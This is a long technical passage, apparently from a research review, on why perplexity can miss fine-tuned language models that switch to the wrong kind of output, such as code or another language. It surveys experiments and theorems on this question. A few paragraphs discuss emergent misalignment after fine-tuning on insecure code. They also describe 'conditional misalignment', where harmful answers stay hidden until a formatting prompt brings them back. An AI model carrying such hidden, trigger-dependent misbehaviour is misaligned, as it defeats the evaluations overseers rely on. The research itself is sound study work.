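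The design can't confirm this, because several things changed together. Half of the general data was always English, so the effect of general data can't be separated from the effect of English. Training also got longer, since three passes in batches of 32 take about 156 steps on the writing data alone and about 2,030 on the largest mixture. The comparison didn't include the assistant before fine-tuning, so the rise over the original model is unknown, and the model trained only on general data has to serve as the baseline. The count also doesn't distinguish a stray Chinese phrase from a whole story in Chinese.

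Li and colleagues interpret the 12.18% as a sign that Chinese narrative patterns are incompatible with writing in English. That may play a part, but a simpler explanation is that the model wrote in Chinese because it was fine-tuned on 1,665 answers in Chinese and none in English. The researchers say they can't tell whether the weak English results came from the Chinese cultural framing or from a lack of English examples.

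### Programs in answer to ordinary questions

The effect in *Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* was much larger. The replication fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct with one pass through the insecure-code examples. It used QLoRA, a form of LoRA that saves memory by storing the frozen original weights at four-bit precision. Each model then gave 2,125 answers, 25 to each of 85 questions.

| Model | Answers in code |
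|---|---|
| Original | 0.3% |
| Fine-tuned on insecure code | 57% |
| Fine-tuned on secure code | 54% |

Fine-tuning on secure code raised the rate by almost as much as fine-tuning on code with security holes, so the content of the programs made little difference. The answers in both datasets were code, and this format spread to questions unrelated to programming.

The author suggests that four-bit precision or LoRA may have prevented the broad misalignment that the original study reported, and says that the code format spread far more readily than a misaligned persona. That fits Zhang and Wu's finding that style takes very little capacity to learn. The post doesn't include a run at full precision or without LoRA, so neither explanation has been tested.

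This is one person's blog post, and the model was already a code specialist. Specialisation alone didn't cause the failure, since the original model answered in code only 0.3% of the time. But it may have made the model more susceptible to shifting towards code, so the same data might have affected a general-purpose model less. The post is good evidence that a format can spread, but it reports no perplexity for any of the three models, so it can't show whether a perplexity check would have missed the problem.

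### Remedies in the training data

The most common remedy is to mix general text into the fine-tuning data. Bethune, Grangier and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection*, fine-tuned models of 41 million to 1.27 billion parameters on 12 kinds of text. They found that 1% of the original training data in the mixture was enough to prevent most forgetting. Their fitted formula for the loss on general text after fine-tuning is:

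L = L₀ + A · D^β / ((1 + Bp)N)^α + E

L₀ is the loss before fine-tuning, D is the number of fine-tuning tokens, N is the size of the model and p is the share of original data in the mixture. The other letters are constants fitted for each kind of text. For source code from GitHub, B is 1,512 and α is 0.61. With these values, setting p to 0.01 protects against forgetting as well as making the model about 16 times larger would, and it shrinks the middle term to less than a fifth of its size.

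Mixing in general text looks less effective by other measures. Zhang and Wu found that adding a small share of Wikipedia text reduced the bias towards biomedical topics and academic style only modestly. Minder and colleagues greatly weakened the activation traces by adding one general example for every ten fine-tuning examples, but this also made one model learn the intended material less well. These results are compatible because average loss, preference for a style and activation traces measure different things. In the mixing experiments described here, only Li and colleagues counted outputs of the wrong type.

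Mixing can also hide a behaviour instead of removing it. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to standard test questions were misaligned. But when they told the model to format its answers as Python strings, 22.3% were misaligned with only 20% insecure code in the mixture. They measured harmful answers, not wrong types, but the document-inference account predicts something similar for both, because a mixture teaches a model to tell two kinds of document apart, and a prompt that resembles the narrow kind can still bring back the behaviour learned from it.

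Another approach is to skip training tokens to which the original model assigns a low probability. Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, skipped every token with a perplexity above 2.5, which means a probability below 0.4. This removed roughly a fifth to a quarter of the tokens. Ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3 8B on Python problems lowered its scores on other tasks by an average of 34.7%. When the low-probability tokens were skipped, those scores fell by 0.16%, and the model also did better on the Python problems.

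This might help against collapse, since the tokens that introduce an unfamiliar format are often ones the original model finds unlikely. But Wu and colleagues measured benchmark scores and did not count answers of the wrong type. Part of the benefit also depended little on which tokens they skipped. In Gemma 2 2B, ordinary fine-tuning lowered the other scores by 38.2%, while fine-tuning that skipped a random quarter of the tokens lowered them by 8.6%.

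Some remedies change the training method as well as the data. Wang and colleagues first trained a small removable prompt to learn the format, then fine-tuned the model with that prompt attached and removed it for other tasks. Accuracy on trivia questions stayed at 17.6%, whereas ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 0.15%. Lee and colleagues added a penalty for answers in the wrong language, because ordinary fine-tuning rewards correct tokens but does not specifically penalize mixed-language text. Their models kept to the right language even at high temperatures.

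## Why a low average can coexist with frequent failures

*Replication of Betley et al. (2025)* reported no perplexity for the Qwen model that gave 57% of its answers in code, but a rough calculation suggests that fine-tuning might have changed it very little. Suppose the test set consists of 200-token prose answers, code and prose differ from the first token, and the fine-tuned model predicts the rest of a prose answer as well as the original does. The original starts in prose 99.7% of the time and the fine-tuned model 43% of the time, so the fine-tuned model has an extra loss of ln(0.997/0.43), or 0.84 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms), once per answer. Averaged over 200 tokens, this is 0.0042 nats per token, which raises perplexity by about 0.4%.

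A slight improvement in how the model predicts prose would hide such a small rise in perplexity. The average can stay low while failures are frequent for four reasons: giving some probability to unwanted text raises the loss only slightly, small chances of switching to it add up over a long completion, large domains outweigh small ones in the average, and the model is never tested on its own mistakes under teacher forcing.

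### Unwanted text costs little

A model can produce noise 99% of the time and still score almost as well as an excellent one. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, explain why, using an argument they credit to van den Oord and Dambre. Take an excellent model *p* and a useless one *q*, and build a third that draws 1% of its samples from *p* and 99% from *q*:

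m(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 q(x)

Since q(x) can't be negative, m(x) is at least 0.01 p(x). The mixture's log loss on any sample is therefore at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats, higher than *p*'s, however bad *q* is. This limit applies to the whole sample, so the maximum extra loss per token shrinks as the text gets longer.

| Length of text | Largest extra cost per token | Largest rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|
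| 50 tokens | 0.092 nats | 9.6% |
| 200 tokens | 0.023 nats | 2.3% |
| 1,000 tokens | 0.0046 nats | 0.5% |
| 10,000 tokens | 0.00046 nats | 0.05% |

For comparison, an improvement in perplexity from 14 to 10 saves 336 nats over 1,000 tokens.

Theis and colleagues, writing about images, point out that the mixture can also improve samples. If *q* reproduces training images, the mixture gives realistic samples 99% of the time, even if *p* gives poor ones, and its log-likelihood is again at most 4.61 nats below that of *p*. They conclude that likelihood and the visual quality of samples are largely independent.

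Prompts weaken the argument, as Theis and colleagues also explain. The mixture picks *p* or *q* once per sample, so the text of a prompt is evidence about which one was picked. After a prompt x, the odds of *p* to *q* are p(x)/q(x) divided by 99. Suppose *q* produces random tokens and *p* predicts each prompt token better by one nat on average. The probability of *p* then rises from 1% to 60% after five tokens and to above 99.999% after 20. A mixture that usually generates noise without a prompt would therefore complete a 20-token prompt well.

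The same argument applies if *q* predicts the prompt as well as *p* does and goes wrong only afterwards. For example, a model that answers questions with programs may still predict the questions well. The prompt then doesn't change the odds between *p* and *q*, so 99% of the answers fail, but the extra loss is still at most 4.61 nats per answer. The estimate for the Qwen model has this form, with 57% in place of 99%.

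*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) describes a language model as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly uniform one. The loss on a token goes to infinity as the probability the model gives it goes to zero, so a model does better if it gives every token a little probability at each step.

The loss penalises a model much more for nearly ruling out a correct word than for giving a little probability to wrong ones. Suppose a word is correct 1% of the time at some position. A model that gives it one chance in a million, but is otherwise accurate, adds 0.082 nats to the average loss there. A model that gives 1% of its probability to tokens that are never correct, but is otherwise accurate, adds 0.010 nats, about an eighth as much. Training on this loss therefore does relatively little to remove a small chance of writing a wrong token.

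### Small chances add up

Suppose a fine-tuned model has a 0.5% chance of switching to code at every token of a French text, and divides the other 99.5% among French tokens in the same proportions as before. The probability of each correct token falls by 0.5%, so perplexity rises by about 0.5%, for example from 12.00 to 12.06. But the chance that a 200-token completion switches to code at some point is 1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

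| Chance of a switch per token | Rise in perplexity | 200-token completions that switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 18% |
| 0.5% | 0.5% | 63% |
| 1% | 1.0% | 87% |

These figures are for sampling from the full distribution. Top-p sampling can cut off such a thin tail. Hewitt and colleagues report that the large GPT-2 model assigns "Trump" a probability of 0.96 after "Donald", so top-p sampling with *p* = 0.95 discards every other word. The example above is therefore a weak argument against perplexity for a model that uses top-p sampling.

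Low-probability tokens can still be sampled where the model has many reasonable options. If no French word has a probability above 0.4%, a code token at 0.5% ranks first. In the Chinese responses that Marchisio and colleagues examined, language switches clustered at such uncertain points. In one response, sampled with *p* = 0.75, the English word "called" ranked third but had a 22% chance of being selected.

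The nine switches in these responses made up 0.6% of the 1,500 tokens but affected five of the 15 responses, or 33%. If every token had an independent 0.6% chance of being a switch, about 45% of 100-token responses would contain at least one. Some of the observed responses had more than one switch, which lowers the share affected. The 33% is a rough figure because it comes from only 15 responses, but it shows how an event that is rare per token can be common per response.

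Marchisio and colleagues also varied the decoding settings. The average word-level pass rate on six languages was 86.5% at a temperature of 1 and 97.2% with greedy decoding. At a temperature of 0.3, lowering *p* from 0.75 to 0.1 raised the rate only from 96.3% to 97.4%. Tighter sampling helped but did not remove every wrong-language word.

In a more realistic example, the risk is concentrated at a few uncertain points. Suppose one token in 20 starts a new sentence, and the model has a 20% chance of switching to code at those tokens only. This adds −ln 0.8, or 0.223 nats, of loss at each of them, which averages 0.011 nats per token and raises perplexity by 1.1%. A completion with ten sentence starts has a 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, chance of staying in French, so 89% of such completions switch to code.

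Top-p sampling with *p* = 0.9 can't remove this risk, because the French tokens add up to only 0.8. The result depends on how the model divides the 20% among code tokens:

- **All of it on "import".** Top-p sampling must keep "import", so at least 89% of completions switch.
- **Spread over many unlikely code tokens.** Top-p sampling keeps about half of the 20%, and 69% of completions switch. With *p* = 0.75, it would remove all the code tokens.
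- **All of it on "import", and no French word above 20%.** "Import" is now the most probable token, so greedy decoding switches at the first sentence end every time.

The last case resembles the language switches that Zhang and colleagues studied. The wrong-language token was often the top choice in those switches, even though a token in the right language was among the top three 99.3% of the time. Perplexity rises only slightly when the right token is a close second, but greedy decoding never picks that token.

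### Large domains outweigh small ones

Perplexity on a mixed test set gives each domain a weight equal to its share of the tokens. The figures below are invented.

| Domain | Share of tokens | Perplexity before fine-tuning | Perplexity after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| English product manuals | 95% | 14 | 10 |
| French news | 5% | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 100% | 14.25 | 10.94 |

The total perplexity is calculated by averaging the logarithms, weighted by each part's share of the test set. After fine-tuning, it is exp(0.95 ln 10 + 0.05 ln 60), or about 10.9. This is 23% lower than the original 14.25, although perplexity on French news, which has a 5% weight, has tripled to 60. Perplexity on French news would have to reach nearly 12,000 before the total returned to 14.25. Even an increase that large would not affect the total if the test set contained no French.

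Scoring each domain separately would reveal this damage, but a perplexity of 60 on French text would not show that French prompts now lead to code, since the model might instead be writing worse French.

A small domain can also fail often without a large rise in its own perplexity. If French perplexity rises by 1.1%, as in the sentence-end example, and French makes up 5% of the tokens, overall perplexity rises by less than 0.06%. Yet 89% of French completions with ten sentence ends would break into code.

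### Teacher forcing skips the model's own mistakes

A switch does more harm the longer it lasts, but ordinary perplexity doesn't measure how long it lasts. The model described earlier has a 0.5% chance per token of switching from French to code. If it returns to French after two tokens on average, about 1% of the tokens in a 200-token completion are code. If it never returns, 37% are. Perplexity on a French article is the same in both cases because the article contains no code.

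Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, compare teacher forcing to a method of imitation learning in which a system copies an expert's recorded actions. A driving system that has seen only good driving gets no practice at returning from the edge of the road. If ε is the average error per token on true text, they bound the total error over T tokens of the model's own text:

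Tε ≤ total error ≤ T²ε

The lower limit applies if mistakes don't accumulate, and the upper limit is the worst case. For 200 tokens, the upper limit is 200 times the lower one, but perplexity reflects only ε.

Arora and colleagues tested this on the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters. They gave it 20,000 openings of 50 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and had it extend each one to at most 512 tokens. The expert was a GPT-2 fine-tuned on the same collection. Accumulated error grew nearly in proportion to the square of the text's length. Log perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with the error per token on true text, but only 0.40 with the error per token on generated text.

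The 0.9997 correlation is expected, because in their theory the two quantities differ only by a constant. Both correlations also compare different lengths of text from one model, so they don't show how well perplexity ranks different models. The faults they describe are mostly repetition and incoherence in English. Greedy decoding, for example, kept repeating a sentence about a naval blockade.

The decoding rule changed the accumulated error even though perplexity stayed the same. The error above the lower limit was 61% with greedy decoding, 49% with top-p sampling at 0.94 and 39% with unrestricted sampling. Top-p sampling can therefore remove unlikely tokens without reducing this kind of accumulation.

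*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (2019) disputes that mistakes grow in this way. It found that models performed somewhat worse when they continued their own text, but the loss was limited and didn't increase with the length of that text. It attributes this to models' ability to recover from a flawed context. Recovery is probably harder after a switch to Python, though, because each new line of Python is further evidence that more will follow.

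More recent work also gives reason to doubt that recovery is reliable. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) edited models' partial answers and compared the continuations with those of the unedited answers. The correctness of the earlier text affected the correctness of the later text.

*Language Drift in Multilingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) studied models that answer from supplied documents. Answers that drifted typically began in the requested language and gradually shifted into English. The models had still kept much of the content: when the researchers translated these answers back, overlap with the reference answers rose from 0.182 to 0.263 for Chinese and from 0.333 to 0.388 for Russian. Some of the documents were in a different language from the requested answer, so the model's own words may not have been the only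 cause of the drift.

Researchers can measure what happens on the model's own text only by generating it. In *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019) compared GPT-2's perplexity on human text (23.7) with the same kind of figure for its own long generations (61.2). The model became much less certain what came next as its text moved further from human writing.

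The problem persisted in larger models. In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) tested four model families, with up to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples from each of three datasets. On Wikipedia passages and stories, uncertainty grew with length at similar rates in large and small models. The researchers estimate that reducing the gap tenfold would take about ten billion times as much data. Larger models improved more on programming problems.

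Cao and colleagues suggest that the growth occurs because a model sometimes produces a token it rarely saw in training, which disrupts the text that follows. Lowering the temperature reduced the growth, and instruction tuning also lowered the models' uncertainty, but both raised log loss. A change that makes long text more stable can therefore worsen the score.

However, uncertainty is an imperfect indicator of emission type. A model that switches from a French article to routine Python might become more certain of the next token, because boilerplate code is easy to predict.

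### A theorem about copying bits

Veličković and colleagues proved that a model can get an answer wrong while its perplexity on that answer is almost perfect. Their task is to copy a string of bits. Given "01010" and a stop symbol, the model should output "01010".

The theorem covers decoder-only Transformers (the design behind most current language models) that use a common class of position encodings. It assumes greedy decoding and a lower limit on every log-probability, which keeps the loss from any single mistake finite. It also assumes that the model can copy one particular string correctly and confidently at any length.

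The proof then has three steps:

1. Take a long string that the model copies correctly and flip one bit. An earlier theorem by Pasten and colleagues shows that, if the string is long enough, such a small change hardly affects the model's output probabilities.
2. The model therefore outputs the original string instead of the altered one, which makes the copy wrong.
3. Only one bit of the copy is wrong. Its cost has a fixed limit, so its effect on the average approaches zero as the string grows.

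Suppose the string has 10,000 bits, and the model gives the flipped bit a probability of one in a million and each of the others 0.9999. The flipped bit adds 13.8 nats to the total loss, but only 0.0014 nats per bit to the average. The perplexity is 1.0015, just above the perfect score of 1, even though the copy is wrong.

The researchers calculated this perplexity with the model's own greedy output as context, so it differs somewhat from the usual held-out score. They also showed that the training signal from the failed string approaches zero as the model's confidence approaches certainty. Further training on that string would then do little to correct the mistake.

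Experiments tested the theory on Google's Gemma 3 4B and on a small Transformer trained on strings of up to 16 bits. They compared two strings, one all zeros and the other all zeros except for a final 1. As the strings grew longer, their perplexities became more alike, while the probability of copying the second string correctly collapsed. The Gemma results were noisy because the model sometimes tried to end the copy early, but the trends matched the theory.

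#### Confidence and accuracy

Averaging over a long string is only part of the trouble. Veličković and colleagues also studied yes-or-no questions, where each answer is a single prediction. They assumed that a model has the same confidence *c* in every answer it gives. With accuracy *a*, its perplexity is:

PPL = exp( −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c) )

The models below are invented.

| Accuracy | Confidence | Perplexity |
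|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 1.65 |
| 85% | 99% | 2.01 |
| 90% | 60% | 1.74 |

The least accurate model has the best perplexity. The model with 90% accuracy has a worse perplexity because it assigns too little probability to its correct predictions, and the one with 85% accuracy does because it assigns so much probability to its wrong ones.

The researchers drew curves of equal perplexity to show how much accuracy must rise to justify a given rise in confidence. If a model with 80% accuracy and 80% confidence becomes 99% confident, its accuracy must rise to 89% to keep the same perplexity. At 85% accuracy, it would make fewer mistakes than before but have worse perplexity.

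#### Distribution shift

To see how often such reversals happen in practice, the researchers trained a Transformer to judge whether a string contained an odd or even number of ones. They trained it on strings of up to 16 bits and saved a copy every 100 steps for 5,000 steps. On new strings of lengths seen in training, log-perplexity and a standard accuracy score had a correlation of −0.94, so lower perplexity usually came with more accurate answers.

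On strings of 128 bits, higher perplexity correlated with higher accuracy. The most accurate copy of the model had one of the worst perplexities and was also among the most confident. Perplexity was thus a good guide to accuracy on text like the training data but misleading on other text. A developer who scores a fine-tuned model only on held-out fine-tuning data is testing it on text like the training data, while users may give it prompts that are quite different.

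An average over many easy predictions can hide one decisive mistake, and this also applies to emission-type collapse. However, these results are not evidence of such collapse. In the copying task, a wrong output is still a bit, so the task cannot show a change in output type, such as a French article turning into Python. The theorem proves that a failing string must exist, but not that users will often encounter one. Neither experiment compared a model before and after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset.

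### Does perfect perplexity guarantee perfect text?

A model with the lowest possible perplexity matches the true distribution everywhere, so it produces code after a French sentence only as often as real documents do. But a perplexity close to the lowest possible does not guarantee behaviour close to this.

Let ε be the model's excess cost per token, meaning its cross-entropy minus the lowest value any model could reach. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how far the model's chance of any event can be from the true chance. For completions of T tokens, the limit is:

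|P(switch under the model) − P(switch in real text)| ≤ √(Tε/2)

With 200 tokens and an excess of 0.01 nats per token, which puts perplexity only 1% above its minimum, the right-hand side is √(2/2), or 1. Two probabilities can never differ by more than 1, so the bound rules out nothing. Braverman and colleagues applied the inequality to language models and noted that their bound is already uninformative when the excess is around 1/T.

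If real text of this kind never switches, the share of completions that switch is at most 1 − exp(−Tε), which is a tighter limit. Both limits appear below for completions of 200 tokens.

| Excess per token | Perplexity above its minimum | Pinsker's limit on switches | Tighter limit on switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 nats | 0.001% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.0001 nats | 0.01% | 10% | 2% |
| 0.001 nats | 0.1% | 32% | 18% |
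| 0.01 nats | 1% | 100% | 86% |

A model can reach the tighter limit. A 0.5% chance of a switch at every token adds a total of 1.0025 nats of loss over 200 tokens, and the chance of at least one switch is 1 − exp(−1.0025), the same 63% as before. The total loss added over a completion limits how often the model can fail, whereas perplexity depends on the average loss per token.

The table gives upper limits, and a model may fail far less often. A model with an excess of 0.01 nats might never write code and only choose slightly odd French words. Developers also can't tell which limit applies to their model, because nobody knows the lowest possible perplexity for real French news. A perplexity of 10 could correspond to an excess of 0.001 nats or 0.3.

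More training data can solve the problem by bringing the excess close to zero if some setting of the model's weights reproduces the true distribution exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in this case, training on log loss with enough data brings the generated text close to real text, and this result does not weaken as the text gets longer.

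If no setting of the model's parameters matches the true distribution of texts exactly, the trained model's error can grow with text length even though a better setting exists. Rohatgi and colleagues measure error by squared Hellinger distance, which is small when two distributions over whole texts nearly agree. In bad cases, the trained model's error exceeds that of the best available setting by a factor proportional to the length of the text. They prove that every training objective that adds up losses token by token has such a factor in some cases. Real language models probably have no exactly matching setting, since a finite model can only approximate all the text people write.

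*Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (2026) reaches a more favourable result by measuring error as the total excess log loss over the whole text. By this measure, training with log loss finds a model close to the best available one, and the comparison doesn't get worse as the text gets longer. The two results are compatible because a total close to the lowest achievable still allows frequent failures unless it is very small.

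*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (2026) shows that minimising the average loss can select the worse model. In its example, one setting of the weights produces text close to the true distribution but has very large losses in a rare context. Those losses dominate the average, so training selects another setting whose text is further from the true distribution. This happens even without any mismatch between the true text used in training and the model's own output.

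## Experiments in which perplexity and generated text disagree

The calculations above show that perplexity could miss a collapse, but not that it ever has. Testing this requires an experiment that measures the perplexity of several models and also examines the text they generate. Few published experiments do both, and the one closest to emission-type collapse was mainly about something else.

### HTML and Python from a retrained BLOOM model

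Schallon (2026), in *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers*, worked on BLOOM-1b7, a multilingual model with 1.7 billion parameters. Its 384 attention heads control how much each token draws on earlier ones, and about 36% of them put most of their weight on the first token, whatever the text. Schallon gave these heads new random weights and set their output to zero so that they would not disrupt the rest of the model at first, then trained them on new text with the other weights frozen.

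One version of the model was trained on a curated corpus, originally designed for a specific research system, that contained HTML-structured pages, code examples and philosophical writing. Another was trained on about 541,000 tokens of C4, a collection of general web text. The repair worked equally well with both, and all 108 heads in the first round of training recovered.

Schallon then gave the original model and the two retrained ones the same 50 prompts, in five categories: open-ended conceptual, technical, narrative, code, and French or Spanish. Each model wrote one completion of up to 100 tokens per prompt, sampled at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.92.

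All three models wrote coherent text, but the one trained on the curated corpus inserted HTML tags into completions across the categories, sometimes continued French prompts with Python, and often switched from Spanish to English. Its prose also became more abstract. After "The container holds", the original model wrote "a high percentage of the total amount", while the curated model wrote "not a single item" and went on to describe what every component requires for its job. The C4 model's text stayed close to the original's, though it was slightly wordier and occasionally switched to English after Spanish prompts.

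Given these sampling settings, the curated model probably assigned a fair probability to HTML and Python in at least some places, rather than producing them only by sampling unlikely tokens.

| Model | Perplexity on 12 held-out prompts | Perplexity on 50 C4 texts | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.45 | 32.42 | Baseline |
| Trained on curated corpus | 28.76 | 74.11 | HTML, some Python after French, frequent English after Spanish |
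| Trained on C4 | 29.59 | 29.30 | Close to the original, some English after Spanish |

On the 12 prompts, which are separate from the 50 used for generation, the model that switched to HTML and Python scored slightly better than the model trained on C4, which mostly didn't. Both scored more than a third worse than the original model. A developer who saw only this column would have had reason to distrust both models, but not to prefer the one trained on C4.

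The choice of prompts helps explain this. Three of the 12 are snippets of JavaScript, SQL and Rust, and several others are philosophical sentences, including one in French and one in German. These prompts are much closer to the curated corpus than most web pages are. The score also covers only the prompts, not what a model would write after them. A gap of less than 3% on 12 short texts is small enough to be chance, so it is safer to say that the test failed to separate the two models than that it ranked the wrong one higher.

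The C4 texts did separate them, with the curated model's perplexity at 74.11, more than twice the original's. That is a clear warning, but a model that had only become worse at predicting ordinary web prose could have had the same score, so the score doesn't point to HTML or Python. The C4 model had an advantage on this test because its training text came from the same part of the collection as the 50 test texts. That may explain why it scored better than the original, but not why the curated model did so badly.

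The curated model's only improvement in perplexity was in what Schallon calls training perplexity, which fell from 16.99 to 15.10. Schallon attributes part of this low score to the model having learned the formatting of its corpus, so its tendency to put HTML into completions may have helped lower the score. It isn't entirely clear which text was scored. Schallon reports that training perplexity rises when a model overfits, which would be strange for a score on the training text. An appendix also states that all perplexity measurements used the 12 prompts, but the original model scored 21.45 on those prompts, not 16.99.

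Held-out perplexity got worse for the curated model on both sets of text, so this is not a case of collapse with a good held-out score. The experiment does show that training perplexity can improve while the output goes wrong, and that a small held-out set can fail to distinguish a model with this fault from one that largely lacks it.

The evidence for even that is limited. Schallon says the faults happened "sometimes" or "frequently" but gives no counts, whereas the COIG-Writer study counted every English prompt that produced Chinese text. Without counts, readers can't calculate an off-type rate or tell whether the faults were concentrated enough to meet the definition of a collapse. Nobody rated the completions blind, so whoever judged them could have known which model wrote each one. The study also covers only one small model, and resetting a third of its attention heads is very different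 from ordinary fine-tuning.

The C4 model's heads went through the same kind of reset, but it still wrote mostly in the right type, so the training text is a more likely cause of the HTML and Python than the reset. But the curated corpus differs from C4 in subject, vocabulary, structure, repetition and mix of languages, and the comparison doesn't show which of these mattered. The curated model also had a second round of training, on 39 more heads, before the generation test, while the C4 model had only one round. This probably doesn't explain the result on the 12 prompts, since the curated model's perplexity after its first round was 27.52, which was also lower than the C4 model's.

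### Wrong answers in the right format

A model can also keep writing the right type of text while the text becomes less true. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs* by repeatedly training Gemma 3 1B, a small instruction-tuned model from Google, on its own output. The model wrote 64-token continuations of Wikipedia passages, the researchers fine-tuned on these for half a pass, and the resulting model wrote the continuations for the next generation. In separate runs, the training mixture was 25%, 50% or 100% generated text, and the rest was real Wikipedia text.

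After each generation, the researchers tested the model on 500 questions from MMLU, a standard collection of exam-style questions. With 25% or 50% generated text, the model kept giving short, properly formatted answers as its accuracy fell. One question, based on a passage about Hernando Cortés, asked about Spanish motives in America. The original model chose the correct answer, "Expanding territories under Spanish control", with a probability of 0.999. By the sixth generation of the 25% run, the model chose a wrong answer, "Escaping oppression at home", with a probability of 0.936, which rose to 0.982 by the tenth.

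| Signal | What happened |
|---|---|
| Answer format | Stayed intact with 25% and 50% generated text while accuracy fell |
| Confidence | Stayed at about 0.93 or higher on the Cortés question after the answer became wrong |
| Perplexity on the model's own text | Stayed stable from generation 5 to 10 with 100% generated text |
| Perplexity on held-out Wikipedia text | Rose sharply with 100% generated text |
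| Variety of vocabulary | Fell to about half its initial level with 100% generated text |

The third row matters most for anyone who uses perplexity to check generated text. By generation 8 of the 100% run, a sample continuation consisted of "the neighboring kingdoms of the neighboring kingdoms" repeated over and over. The model's perplexity on its own text remained stable at this stage because a loop is easy to predict, especially for the model that produced it. Another automatic measure wrongly showed improvement late in the 100% run. A separate model estimated whether each response followed from the correct answer, and this score rose, apparently because long stretches of gibberish happened to share words with the correct answers.

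Perplexity on held-out text did much better in a further comparison by Keisha and colleagues, where it correctly ranked two series of models by how quickly they lost accuracy. They trained one series on general Wikipedia text and the other on passages related to world religions, then asked both about world religions. The general series lost 0.84 percentage points of accuracy per generation, and its perplexity climbed to about 170. The religion series lost 0.05 points per generation, and its perplexity reached only 35.

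Perplexity could not have predicted how much accuracy would depend on the form of the question, because each generation is a single model with one perplexity on the Wikipedia test text, however the researchers phrase their questions. On US history, with 50% generated text, average accuracy over ten generations was 72% when the prompt asked for a short answer, 58% for an ordinary multiple-choice question and 41% when worked examples came first.

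The study used one small model, and its worked example is flawed. Generation 0 is the unmodified model in every run, yet the example lists a wrong answer there for the 100% run and a correct one for the other two. Research on recursive training is also hard to compare across papers. *Toward Evaluating Model Collapse in LLMs* (Minchev, Alexandrov and colleagues) describes the evidence as fragmented, partly because researchers measure collapse in different ways.

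#### Perplexity on generated text

The perplexity of generated text can also mislead outside recursive training, even when a separate model does the scoring. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) used a separate model, OLMo 2 13B, to score several continuations. The two with the lowest perplexity were one made up of repetitions and one with very simple vocabulary and structure. The one with the highest perplexity was short and well formed but used the word "carrot" in an unusual place.

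In a more extreme example, *Hacking Generative Perplexity* (2026) compares trained diffusion language models, which produce a passage by refining it in several steps, with simple, untrained sampling rules. The trained models write fluent, grammatical English, while the rules produce ungrammatical word lists or repeating loops. Yet the rules match or beat the trained models on perplexity and a common measure of word variety.

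Text with low perplexity can also contain factual errors. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) studied fine-tuning with differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can affect the model. The privately trained models often produced text with lower perplexity than the non-private model did, but the non-private model had higher factual scores across topics.

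Computing the perplexity of generated completions therefore doesn't work as a test of emission type, because routine code could easily have lower perplexity than a thoughtful answer in prose. Conversely, a person who checked only the type of each answer in the Gemma study would have passed the wrong answers about Cortés, because they were in good English.

### Better text with much worse perplexity

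In all the cases so far, some score made the text look better than it was, but a score can also make text look worse. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2025) deliberately overfitted several models by training each one 20 times over on the same 2,000 story extracts, until it predicted them almost perfectly. Developers normally stop training much earlier, when loss on held-out text starts to rise.

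The researchers then took 300 passages from Wikipedia, fiction and BBC News, gave the models the first 32 tokens of each and had them continue with greedy decoding. Human raters compared each continuation with the one in the original passage and could call the two equally good. The preference figures below are for texts of 256 tokens and include those ties.

| Model | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Preferred or equal before | Preferred or equal after |
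|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 245 | 467 | 4.9% | 34.3% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 34 | 545 | 17.1% | 45.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36 | 389 | 25.6% | 42.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29 | 255 | 34.4% | 52.4% |

The perplexities are high partly because they cover only the 32-token openings, which give a model little context. On the full passages, the perplexity of the 8-billion-parameter Llama still rose nearly eightfold, from 13.1 to 103.

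Greedy decoding makes the original models look worse than they would in normal use because it tends to make them repeat themselves. With top-p sampling, the original 8-billion-parameter Llama reached 38.5%, much closer to the overfitted version's 42.9%. At 128 tokens the two were nearly equal, at 50.5% and 50.1%. Sampling therefore gave most of the improvement over greedy decoding without any training, though the overfitted models kept an advantage in longer texts.

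#### Why the score gets worse

The overfitted models put most of their probability on a single token. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the average probability of the top token rose from 48% to 74%. Suppose a passage reads "She put the cup on the shelf". The original model gives "table" a probability of 0.5 and "shelf" 0.1, while the overfitted model gives "table" 0.98 and "shelf" 0.001. Under greedy decoding, both models produce "table", which also fits the sentence. But the loss on "shelf" is 2.3 nats for the original model and 6.9 for the overfitted one.

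This is the reverse case of the trade between confidence and accuracy that Veličković and colleagues analysed. *Beyond Temperature* (Li, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, found that the share of held-out tokens on which a model's top choice differed from the actual next token stayed fairly stable during hyperfitting, even though perplexity rose sharply. The models were wrong about as often as before, but much more confident when they were wrong.

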